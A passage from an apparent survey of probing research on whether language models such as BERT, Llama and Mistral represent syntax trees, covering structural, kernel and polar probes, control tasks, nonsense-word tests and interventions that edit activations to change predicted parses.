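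There is no particular reason why a model should store trees in a form that a linear map can recover. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the matrix B but passed its output through a kernel, a function that compares two vectors in a non-linear way. Their best one, the radial basis function kernel, gives

squared distance(i, j) = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²)

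where σ is a fixed width. The probe has no more entries to learn than the linear one. In multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on 104 languages, it raised UUAS in all six languages tested, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. White and colleagues point out that the kernel resembles the formula for attention, and they suggest that it recovers the tree in a form that attention heads could use.

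The predicted squared distance can never exceed 2, however, so the kernel probe is accurate for immediate neighbours, the only pairs UUAS counts, and poor at long distances. It ranked the full set of distances worse than the linear probe did in three of the six languages. The linear baseline may also have been weak, because White and colleagues took vectors from the last layer and their formula for the linear probe fits plain distance rather than its square. The kernel probe's gain is evidence that a linear map misses something in that layer, but a better linear baseline might reduce the gain.

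Another non-linear option replaces ordinary space with hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows with depth. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) uses such a probe to recover hierarchical information from BERT. Hyperbolic space is not required to represent a tree, because the squared-distance construction fits one in ordinary space.

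### Adding the type and direction of links

In "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat", both nouns are one link from the verb. A perfect structural probe would give the same distances between word positions in both sentences, so the distances would not show which animal is the subject. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) recovers the subject from the direction of the vector B(h_i − h_j), whose length still gives the distance.

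Their polar probe is still a single matrix. Its loss adds a term to Hewitt and Manning's that pushes links of the same grammatical type to be parallel and links of different types to be perpendicular. After training, they average the vectors for each type to get a typical direction for subjects, objects and so on. The probe assigns a new link to the type whose direction it matches most closely, and identifies the head by whether the link points along that direction or against it.

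The two terms of the loss cannot both reach zero in every sentence. "The keys to the cabinet" contains two links between a noun and its article. If those links were exactly parallel and of equal length, "The" and "the" would be as far apart as "keys" and "cabinet", which is one link. The tree puts the two articles three links apart. Exact tree distances require a separate direction for every link, while exact types require links of the same type in a sentence to share a direction. The compromise did little harm in the models that Diego-Simón and colleagues tested, where the polar probe's UUAS matched the structural probe's.

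Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how well the angle between two links showed whether the links were of the same type, with chance at 50%. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74% and the raw activations 80%. A polar probe on an untrained model scored 50%. The raw activations scored well above chance without syntactic training, which the researchers attribute to part of speech, since nouns sit near other nouns and verbs near other verbs. A link from a noun to an article therefore tends to point the same way in every sentence.

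A stricter measure, the labelled attachment score, counts a link as correct only if its type and direction are also right. At layer 16, where all three models peaked, BERT-large scored 70.2%, Llama-2-7B 62.9% and Mistral-7B 60.6%. BERT-large is by far the smallest of the three, but it has an advantage in this test because it is bidirectional. In a causal model such as Llama, the vector at "keys" cannot depend on "rust", which comes later, so only the vector at "rust" can encode the link between them. A lower score for a causal model is therefore not direct evidence that it has learned less syntax.

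Diego-Simón and colleagues also compared "The book fascinates my teacher" with versions that have a relative clause between "book" and "fascinates", sometimes with a further phrase inside that clause. In a two-dimensional projection of the probe's output, the words of the main clause kept almost the same positions in all of them. A hierarchical code should produce this result, although the comparison used only 100 sentences built to a common pattern.

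### One probe for many languages

If a probe only learned facts about English word order, it should do badly on other languages. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) tested this in 11 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Finnish and Indonesian. Their trees came from Universal Dependencies, a consistent scheme for annotating many languages. They compared the result for each language with the better of two baselines, which were a chain linking neighbouring words and a copy of the model with randomly reset layers.

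| Training data for the probe | Average UUAS (%) | Gain over the better baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The language tested | 76.8 | 22.0 |
| The best single other language | 68.5 | 13.7 |
| All ten other languages | 70.4 | 15.5 |
| All eleven languages | 74.1 | 19.2 |

A probe with no training data in the target language thus achieves about 70% of the possible gain. This is an average, and the share varies widely by language. In Chinese, the probe trained on the other ten languages beat the baseline by only 7 points, against 22 for one trained on Chinese. The probes worked best at layers 7 and 8 and gained nothing beyond about 64 or 128 dimensions, as in English BERT. Chi and colleagues' English score of 80.1% is well above the 62.8% that White and colleagues obtained from multilingual BERT with a kernel. The two studies differ in several ways, but the gap suggests that the choice of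 layer and training set can matter more than whether the map is linear.

French allowed a closer test of word order, because some French adjectives come before the noun and others after it. Probes trained on languages that almost always put the adjective first recovered 86.2% of the links between French nouns and adjectives when the adjective came after the noun, and 84.3% when it came before. The probes therefore detect something about a noun and its adjective that does not depend on their order.

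Chi and colleagues also plotted the difference between the transformed vectors of each word and its head. These differences formed clusters that largely agreed with the Universal Dependencies labels in both English and French, although the probe was trained only on distances. Relation types were therefore visible in multilingual BERT before the polar probe added an explicit term for them. Some of the clustering probably reflects parts of speech, as it does for raw activations in English.

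### Which parts of the tree appear first

An ordinary probe gives one tree per layer. *Derivational Probing* (2025) compares how quickly different parts of the tree become recoverable across layers. It separates the links between the main verb and its direct dependents (the frame of the clause) from the links inside smaller phrases. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", the link between "keys" and "rust" belongs to the frame, and the other four belong to the subject phrase.

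The method trains a probe at each layer on a learned weighted average of that layer and all those below it, then records the UUAS for each part of the tree. The expected layer of a part is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by how much each layer improved the score. If the score for subject phrases rose from 40% to 60% at layer 1 and to 80% at layer 2, then stayed there, the expected layer would be (20 × 1 + 20 × 2) / 40 = 1.5.

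The experiment used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the small phrases had lower expected layers than the frame of the clause, which *Derivational Probing* describes as bottom-up construction. In GPT-2, the causal model in the comparison, the two kinds of structure emerged at about the same layers, so the bottom-up order does not hold for transformers in general.

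The distance between words could also explain the order more simply. Links inside a phrase usually join words that are close together, while a subject can be far from its verb, so a model that gathered information from nearby words first would produce the same order without assembling any phrases. A test to separate the two explanations would have to compare links inside phrases with links in the frame that span the same number of words.

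*Derivational Probing* then relates the timing to subject-verb agreement, with sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". The frame of the clause tended to appear too early when BERT-base scored the ungrammatical version higher, and too late when BERT-large did. The paper infers that there is an optimal range of layers for building the frame. This is weak support for a general rule, because the two models failed on only 16 and 17 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and the deviations go in opposite directions. It also does not show that changing the timing would correct the errors.

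### The choice of grammar

Hewitt and Manning chose to predict distances partly to avoid disputes about heads, such as whether a preposition heads its phrase. Distances avoid only some of these disputes, because the place of "to" in the tree still affects the distance between "cabinet" and "rust" that the probe has to fit. A high score does not resolve the disputes either, since Kulmizev's probes could fit trees of both kinds. White and colleagues warn that another linguistic formalism might have changed their results.

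A treebank also limits the distinctions that its scores can reveal. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for a distinction from the Minimalist Program, Noam Chomsky's framework for describing how a grammar builds sentences. In this theory, the grammar completes a sentence in stretches called phases, and most of a phase becomes inaccessible to later operations once it is complete. Chen and Chin compared three kinds of question:

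- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In the dependency parse that they intended, the lower subject ("him" or "he") is one link from the lower verb in "him eat", "he ate" and "him to eat". They trained structural probes on Universal Dependencies trees at every layer of 13 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and applied the probes to 1,000 sets of questions. Compared with "him eat", the predicted distance between the lower subject and the lower verb was shorter for "he ate" and longer for "him to eat". Both differences appeared at a majority of layers in every model. They were typically 0.1 to 0.3, while the average prediction was between 2 and 3.

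The extra "to" could lengthen the distance between subject and verb in "him to eat", but it cannot explain why "he" and "ate" are closer than "him" and "eat", since the words are adjacent in both pairs. The choice of main verb doesn't explain the whole pattern either. The subject and verb were still closer in the clause with a tensed verb when both questions used "expect", as in "What did she expect he ate?"

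Chen and Chin propose that words in the same completed phase end up closer together, and that the tensed clause adds a phase containing both the subject and the verb. The first claim is an added assumption, because phase theory does not cover distances between vectors. They also have to assume that the added phase pulls the subject and verb together more than another phase boundary between them pushes them apart. They therefore present phases as one possible account.

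Dependency grammar offers another possible explanation. Chen and Chin acknowledge an analysis in which "him" attaches to "expect" instead of "eat", which would put "him" and "eat" two links apart. The automatic parser they used to check their questions kept the distance constant, but the probes learned from a human-annotated treebank. If its annotators attached such pronouns to the higher verb, the probes would have learned a longer distance for "him to eat" than for "he ate", and phases would not be needed to explain the difference. How the annotators treated "him eat" would matter in the same way. Comparing probes trained on each annotation would test this explanation.

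Chen and Chin also replaced the main verb's activations with those from another kind of question. The predicted distances shifted as the phase account requires in 8 of the 13 models, but this result does not show whether the models' word predictions rely on this structure.

### What a tree of words leaves out

Even a probe with a perfect UUAS would leave much of a constituency tree undetermined. Cutting the link between "keys" and "cabinet" divides the example into "to the cabinet" and "The keys … rust". Only "to the cabinet" is a phrase, but an undirected tree does not show which of the two is the phrase. The depth probe can supply the direction of the link, and the polar probe both its direction and its type.

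Even with all the directions and labels, a dependency tree leaves some groupings ambiguous. In "Water rusts keys", both nouns depend directly on the verb. A standard constituency tree first groups "rusts keys" into a verb phrase and then combines it with "Water", but the dependency tree has no node for that verb phrase. In "old keys to the cabinet", "old" and "cabinet" both attach to "keys", so the tree is the same whether "old" modifies "keys" alone or the larger phrase "keys to the cabinet". The dependency tree therefore also omits the order in which the words combine. *Derivational Probing* does not recover this order, because the layer at which a link becomes recoverable need not match the step at which a grammar would combine the words.

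These omissions arise because the probe measures distances between words, and a phrase such as "rusts keys" has no vector of its own to measure. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest extending their approach to phrase-structure grammars, which would let researchers test which theory of grammar best fits the activations. Until such a probe exists, a high UUAS is evidence for links between words, from which an observer partly reconstructs the phrases.

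## Ruling out easier explanations of a probe's success

A high UUAS shows that a tree is recoverable, which is only the first of the four tests for a positive verdict. The probe may have succeeded by memorising answers for particular words, by relying on what the words mean, or by using the fact that words close together in the tree are usually close together in the sentence. Researchers have designed a check for each possibility. They have also compared many models to see whether those with more accurate trees are better at grammar.

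### Memorised answers

A probe trains on thousands of annotated sentences, so it could learn facts about English grammar that the language model itself does not represent. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed what has become the usual check, which is to train another probe of the same kind on a control task where knowing grammar does not help.

The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random answer, which stays the same in all sentences. When the real task is to find each word's head, there are three possible answers: the word attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Suppose the draw gives "keys" the first word, "cabinet" the last word and "to" itself. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", the right answer is then "The" for "keys", "rust" for "cabinet" and "to" for "to". A probe can only learn these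 answers by identifying each word from its vector and memorising the answer that goes with it. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 90% on real heads and 60% on random ones has a selectivity of 30 points. If it scored 90% on both, it could have reached its score on real heads by memorising words, so that score would be weak evidence about the model.

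Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, one of the models that Hewitt and Manning used. The bilinear probe in the table compares two word vectors using a single matrix, and the probes with a hidden layer are small neural networks.

| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
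| Head of each word, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head of each word, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, adding the hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points and lowered selectivity by more than 21 points. When predicting heads, the probe with a hidden layer learned the random answers slightly better than the real ones. Dropout, which randomly sets some inputs to zero during training, raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7 but hardly helped the larger probes. Shrinking the hidden layer worked better. Reducing it from 1,000 units to 10 raised the part-of-speech probe's selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points.

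These results favour small linear probes, but the table doesn't include a structural probe. Limisiewicz and Mareček tested one on BERT-large with both real and random trees. It predicted distances in the real trees far better, so memorisation is a poor explanation for its success.

Selectivity also depends on the vectors, which complicates comparisons. The linear part-of-speech probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but it was more selective there. Its selectivity of 31.4 on the second layer implies a control-task score of about 65%, compared with 71% on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to extract from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with a probe that gets its labels by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels,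 which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper had found the opposite. The paper concludes that a probe's accuracy on random labels is not necessarily due to the probe alone, because the model's vectors may also help with the control task.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question behind the control task. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount by which a vector R reduces uncertainty about an annotation T:

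I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the annotation, in bits, when the vector is unknown, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains when it is known. Suppose a noun is equally likely to be a subject or an object, so that H(T) is 1 bit. If a probe always gives the correct answer a probability of 80%, the remaining uncertainty is at most −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits, so the vectors contain at least 0.68 bits about the answer. A probe that always gives the correct answer 95% raises this minimum to 0.93 bits. The vectors are the same in both cases, and the weaker probe just gives a lower estimate of what they contain. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. They see no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that encodes the structure.

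Their argument is awkward for probing in general because it implies that a perfect probe could recover the parse as well from the text as from BERT's vectors. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, and processing cannot add information, so the vectors cannot contain more information about the parse than the words do. They almost certainly contain no less, since two different sentences are very unlikely to produce identical vectors.

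Pimentel and colleagues made a more informative comparison. They replaced each of BERT's vectors with a fixed vector for the same word, which removes the context, and measured how much information was lost. BERT gave more information about parts of speech than the fixed vectors in only five of 11 languages. It gave more about the grammatical relation between two linked words in all 11, but the advantage was at most 12%. Most of the information needed for these labels is therefore in the words themselves. This may not be true for deciding which words are linked, because ELMo's UUAS in Hewitt and Manning's experiment was almost three times as high with context as without it.

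The objection refutes the idea that a probe measures how much syntactic information a model has. It doesn't settle how easily that information can be extracted, a notion Pimentel and colleagues agree needs a better definition. Ease of extraction matters to whether the model uses the information, because its later layers are also limited in what they can extract. An attention head, for example, cannot run an arbitrary parser on the vectors it reads. Selectivity roughly measures this ease by comparing how well a probe of a given size learns grammar with how well it learns arbitrary facts about the same words.

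More recent studies design controls for specific shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps the effect of position and removes everything else. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. In small models trained on nested brackets, the real probes reached 100% accuracy and the controls about 24%, the score that position alone gives.

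A probe could have high selectivity without detecting any syntax. The control task gives each word a random answer, so it can only expose memorisation of words, and a probe that relied on word meaning or word order could still pass. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which is too strong a conclusion for syntax.

### Nonsense words

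In "The keys to the cabinet rust", a probe might link "keys" to "rust" because metal objects rust. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this possibility with Jabberwocky sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on sentences in which made-up words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The example might become "The blorns to the sprimp glake". Each made-up word has the same grammatical form as the word it replaces, so the parse stays the same. A probe that detects only syntax should do equally well on both versions.

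The experiment tested two probes on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. One of them, the perceptron probe, is trained to predict the correct spanning tree directly instead of the correct distances. Its UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences. All three models still beat the baselines, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than vectors that contain only a word's identity and position.

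The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by how well it ranked tree distances, and compared it with a baseline that gives every sentence of the same length the same typical tree. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 for a chain that links each word to the next.

A fixed tree is a strong baseline partly because undirected trees are simple. Five words can form only 125 of them, and some are much more common than others. If each link also has a direction and one of 36 labels, the number of possible trees exceeds a billion. Probes that recover directions and labels, such as the polar probe, therefore face a harder test.

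The drop does not measure how much syntax BERT has, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not claim that it does. Their probes were trained on real words, so they may have learned to rely on meaning even where the vectors also contained a purely syntactic signal. Training the probes on nonsense sentences would test this, but the researchers had too few made-up words. The models may also parse unfamiliar words less accurately. Meaning is a legitimate clue to structure, too. In "She hit the man with the umbrella", grammar alone does not settle whether "with the umbrella" describes the man or the hitting. A model that used meaning to build a tree, and then used the tree, would therefore do worse on nonsense. Still, scores on ordinary text overstate what the probes recover from syntax alone. BERT's remaining lead under the perceptron probe is evidence of some structure beyond the meaning and position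 of individual words.

### Distance in the sentence

Most links in a treebank join nearby words, so a probe can do well by preferring short links. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, measured this preference. They trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and tested the probes on ordinary text and on 80,000 sentences built from templates.

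Some templates put adverbs between the subject and the verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", which separates them without adding a second noun that the probe could mistake for the subject. A distance of three words reduced the probes' accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy declined more slowly than the structural probe's.

Accuracy also fell with depth in the tree. In ordinary text, the probes found links ten levels down about as well as a calculation on the raw activations did, so training the probes gained nothing at that depth. The distance between linked words matters more than their depth. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are next to each other. In sentences like this, the probes found the inner pairs more often than the outer ones.

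A word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, hardly affected the probes' performance. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer that the probes should work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deeply nested ones. This seems to conflict with the Jabberwocky results, but those involved made-up words, which lack the meaning and familiar part of speech that an unexpected real word still has.

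The preference for short links causes errors in sentences like the running example. For "The keys to the cabinet are big", Diego-Simón and colleagues report that the probe tends to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet". A tree has a fixed number of links, so the extra one displaces a correct link, often the one between "to" and "cabinet". In sentences with one phrase like "to the cabinet", wrong parses outnumbered correct ones, although the problem was smaller for BERT-large. Errors were more common when the verb had the wrong number, as in "The keys to the cabinet rusts". In Hewitt and Manning's four illustrations, such a verb had not seemed to disturb the tree, but this larger test shows that it can.

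The probe was also less accurate when both nouns had the same number, as in "The keys to the cabinets rust", but language models predict the verb more confidently in such sentences. These results could both occur even if the model uses the tree, because a model that mistook "cabinets" for the subject would still choose the plural "rust".

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, examined the links by grammatical relation. They trained structural probes on BERT-base and four other transformers, including GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B, and calculated the share of true links recovered for each of 42 relations. For BERT-base, three properties of a relation explained about 74% of the variation in these scores:

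- The average distance between the two words, on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the distance lowers the predicted score by about 17 points.
- The spread of those distances. For a given average, relations with more varied distances have higher scores, because they include more short links.
- The variety of the heads. Vigneaux and colleagues measure this with a form of entropy that treats similar words as partly the same. Each additional bit lowers the predicted score by about 8 points.

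The effects had the same direction in all five models. Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of variety as a sign that the models' abstraction is limited, since a fully abstract subject relation would not depend on which verbs are its heads. The limit could also lie in the probe, which has to fit every kind of head with one linear map.

Distance affects accuracy more for some relations than for others. Accuracy hardly changed with distance for links between a verb and a clause that serves as its object, such as the link between "think" and "needs" in "I think he needs cookies". A simple preference for nearby words cannot explain this, since about a tenth of these links span 17 words or more.

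Vigneaux and colleagues also probed a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words shuffled. Its best UUAS was 9.3%, against 81.5% for BERT-base, and the effect of distance almost disappeared. The probe therefore cannot build the tree just from which words tend to occur together. But the gap between the two models reflects word order as well as grammar. Linking each word to the next scores far higher than 9.3% on the same newspaper corpus, so the probe could not even recover which words were adjacent from the shuffled model's vectors.

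Word order therefore explains much of the variation between links, but not the whole score, since good probes recover far more of the tree than a chain linking adjacent words does. The probes are least reliable on links that cross other nouns, where a tree and word order give different predictions. A probe can fail on those links and still have a high average UUAS.

### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

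If a model uses the tree that a probe recovers, one might expect models with more accurate trees to be better at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Of these, 21 predict the next word, including GPT-2, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. The rest are bidirectional models and T5 models, which combine a bidirectional part with one that generates text.

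Agarwal and colleagues trained three syntactic probes on newspaper sentences with automatic parses. They scored the structural probe and its orthogonal version by unlabeled undirected attachment score (UUAS). The third probe predicts each word's head, so its score also depends on the direction of the links. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they subtracted each word's initial vector from its vector at the probed layer. They then applied the best probe for each model to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and compared the probe's score with the model's accuracy on the minimal pairs.

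A model with generally better activations might do well on both measures without using the tree. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe on a task without syntax, predicting the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in text. In a test with 500 words, each in ten different sentences, the control probe's output for a word hardly changed with the context. If this probe predicted BLiMP scores as well as the syntactic probes did, syntax would not be needed to explain the connection.

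None of the syntactic probes had a significant relationship with overall BLiMP accuracy:

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with a UUAS ten points higher would score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The structural probe explains about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores between models, as measured by adjusted R², which corrects for chance. Adding the control probe left the adjusted R² almost unchanged, at 0.051.

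Agarwal and colleagues also ran the analysis separately for 13 areas of grammar. The structural probe gave a significant result in only one, the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to (p = 0.019, adjusted R² = 0.268). For subject-verb agreement, where a tree should be especially useful, the slope was slightly negative and far from significant. The control probe also predicted accuracy in one area, irregular word forms (adjusted R² = 0.299), although its training had nothing to do with word forms. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that an isolated correlation of this kind is weak evidence for syntax.

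An overall UUAS might miss a connection between the probe's success and the model's grammatical choices because it counts many links that have no bearing on those choices. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link joins "prints" and "aggravate". Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the structural probe found the critical link in two difficult sets on agreement and two on questions and similar clauses, where the link joins a word like "what" to its verb. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe's search for the link and the model's judgment of the sentence pair both succeeded or both failed in only 40–60% of cases. Unrelated outcomes often match about this much. For example, if a probe finds 60% of the links and the model judges 70% of the pairs correctly, the outcomes would match in 54% of cases by chance (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3).

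The study also compared sentences within each model. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models with a significantly higher average UUAS on the pairs they judged correctly than on the pairs they got wrong. For most models and most kinds of sentence, the accuracy of the recovered tree did not predict whether the model would choose the grammatical version.

### Comparing models and explaining one model

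These results are good evidence against using UUAS to rank models by their grammar, but much weaker evidence about whether any particular model uses its tree. Suppose all 32 models relied on a tree for agreement but stored it in forms that a linear probe could recover more or less well. Their UUAS would vary for reasons that had no effect on behaviour, and the comparison could find no correlation. Conversely, more training data could improve both a model's trees and its estimates of which word sequences are common, which would produce a correlation even if the model predicted verbs from those sequences alone.

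The sample is also small, at 32 models. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, but with this sample size only correlations of about 0.35 or more are significant at the usual 5% level. By a standard calculation, the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a correlation above 0.5. This range is too narrow, because several of the models belong to the same family and are not independent.

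The comparison of critical links has another problem for the 21 models that predict the next word. These models choose between "aggravate" and "aggravates" at "vase", before a probe can recover the link between "prints" and the verb. If the probe misses that link, the model may still have identified the right subject when it chose the verb. Agarwal and colleagues also selected the layer for each probe by the probe's accuracy on newspaper sentences, and that layer may not be the one that matters for agreement.

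Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models because, they explain, their mostly negative results left no correlation to test for a causal link. But a model can depend on its own tree even if UUAS does not predict grammatical accuracy across models, so the missing correlation does not justify skipping the intervention.

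## Editing the recovered parse and measuring the effect on predictions

To test whether a model uses its syntax tree, researchers change its activations and measure the effect on its predictions. Some remove the information that a probe relies on. Others change the activations until the probe outputs a different parse, then run the later layers on the edited activations. Replacement is the stricter test because the predictions have to change in the way the new parse requires.

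### Removing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic information from BERT-base in five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the vectors at one layer.
2. Delete the directions that the classifier uses. If it reads a noun's number from the first entry of (2, 3), the result is (0, 3).
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and delete its directions too.
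4. Stop when a new classifier scores no more than one point above always guessing the most common label.
5. Pass the vectors to the rest of the model and count how often it predicts the right word.

The repetition is necessary because a model can encode the same property in several directions. Deleting any direction from a vector may do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows the results for the last layer when the words were visible in the input. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

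| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
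| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing basic part of speech gave the clearest result. It lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by less than five. When the words were masked, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences BERT predicted words of the wrong part of speech, such as "rotate" for "and" and "say" for "of". Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered prediction accuracy.

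Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction, but their evidence for this is weak. They removed the type of each link, such as "subject", rather than the tree itself. For unmasked words, removal left only 30 of the 768 dimensions, so the random control did almost as much damage. For masked words, the procedure called for removing 820 directions, more than the vector has, so nothing was left and accuracy was 4.7% for both the removal and the control.

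Phrase boundaries are the property closest to constituent structure. Deleting them slightly improved accuracy for unmasked words, but for masked words it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends. These deletions were made after the last layer, when only the word prediction remains. If BERT uses phrase boundaries to determine which words exchange information, it must do so earlier. When Elazar and colleagues removed the boundaries from earlier layers, accuracy for masked words fell most at layers 5 to 7, although the loss for phrase starts was still small.

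### Marking a word as inside or outside a relative clause

Removing syntactic information cannot show what a model would do if that information were different. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) changed a single feature in BERT's activations, whether a word is inside a relative clause. They made two edited versions, one that represents the word as inside a relative clause and one that represents it as outside, and measured how the edits changed BERT's errors in subject-verb agreement.

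In "The key that the guards carry ___ rusty", the missing verb belongs to the main clause, so it should be "is". If the edit marks the missing word as inside the relative clause, and the model uses this mark to find the subject, the model should become more likely to predict "are", which agrees with "guards". Marking the word as outside the clause should make this error less likely.

The same hypothesis also predicts that the edit should have no effect when both nouns are plural, because the verb is plural under either analysis, or when the sentence has no relative clause. An edit that only damaged the activations would probably cause errors in these sentences too. As a further control, the experiment repeated the edit in ten random subspaces. It also tested whether an edit derived from one type of relative clause worked on another, as it should if the model has a general category for relative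 clauses.

Ravfogel and colleagues report that BERT's representations of relative clauses affect its agreement predictions. This is evidence that BERT uses some syntactic information, but a model could mark each word as inside or outside a relative clause without representing the full tree.

### Switching between two parses of one sentence

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, edited the whole tree. They used ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", where the missing word depends on the parse:

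- (The woman saw the boy) and (the dog was falling).
- The woman saw (the boy and the dog) were falling.

In the first reading, "dog" is the only subject of "falling". In the second, the woman saw that both the boy and the dog were falling, so the verb is plural. The two dependency trees put the same words at different distances from each other. In the table, the first noun, "boy", is the head of "the boy and the dog".

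| Pair of words | Links when "was" is correct | Links when "were" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| boy – dog | 3 | 1 |
| dog – falling | 1 | 2 |
| boy – falling | 2 | 1 |
| saw – boy | 1 | 2 |

The edit starts from BERT's own activations z at one layer. A structural probe p predicts the distances, and the loss L measures how far they are from those of the parse the researchers want, s′. Gradient descent then changes the activations in small steps:

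z ← z − η∇L(p(z), s′)

Here η is the step size, and the gradient ∇L is taken with respect to z. Unlike in probe training, the probe stays fixed and the activations change. If the probe puts "boy" and "dog" 2.5 links apart and the target is 1, the edit moves their vectors closer together in the directions the probe uses. Tucker and colleagues continued until the loss had not improved for 5,000 steps, then passed the edited activations to the remaining layers. If BERT uses the tree, editing toward the second parse should raise the probability of "were" relative to "was", and editing toward the first should lower it.

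The experiment tested 243 sentences of this form on BERT-large, with separate probes for each layer. Edits through a distance probe shifted the predictions as expected, most clearly with a three-layer non-linear probe. With that probe, the plural parse significantly raised the probability of plural words at BERT layers including 6 to 14. At layers 4 to 21, it raised that probability significantly more than the singular parse did. The linear distance probe had a weaker effect, and the depth probe produced no consistent change.

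"Boy" is one link from the root in the first parse and two in the second, so the depth probe had a difference to edit. Tucker and colleagues therefore suggested that BERT relies on something like tree distance.

The shift towards "were" may have a simpler explanation. Nouns joined by "and" usually take a plural verb, so an edit towards the parse that joins them might also add a "plural" mark, which BERT could use without using the tree. Results on a second set of 60 sentences make this less likely to be the whole explanation. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", the missing word could be "she", which makes the vet the object of "scratched", or "immediately", which makes the vet the subject of "ran". Neither choice depends on whether a noun is singular or plural. With the three-layer distance probe at layers 5 to 19, editing towards the parse that calls for an adverb raised the probability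 of adverbs significantly more than editing towards the other parse did.

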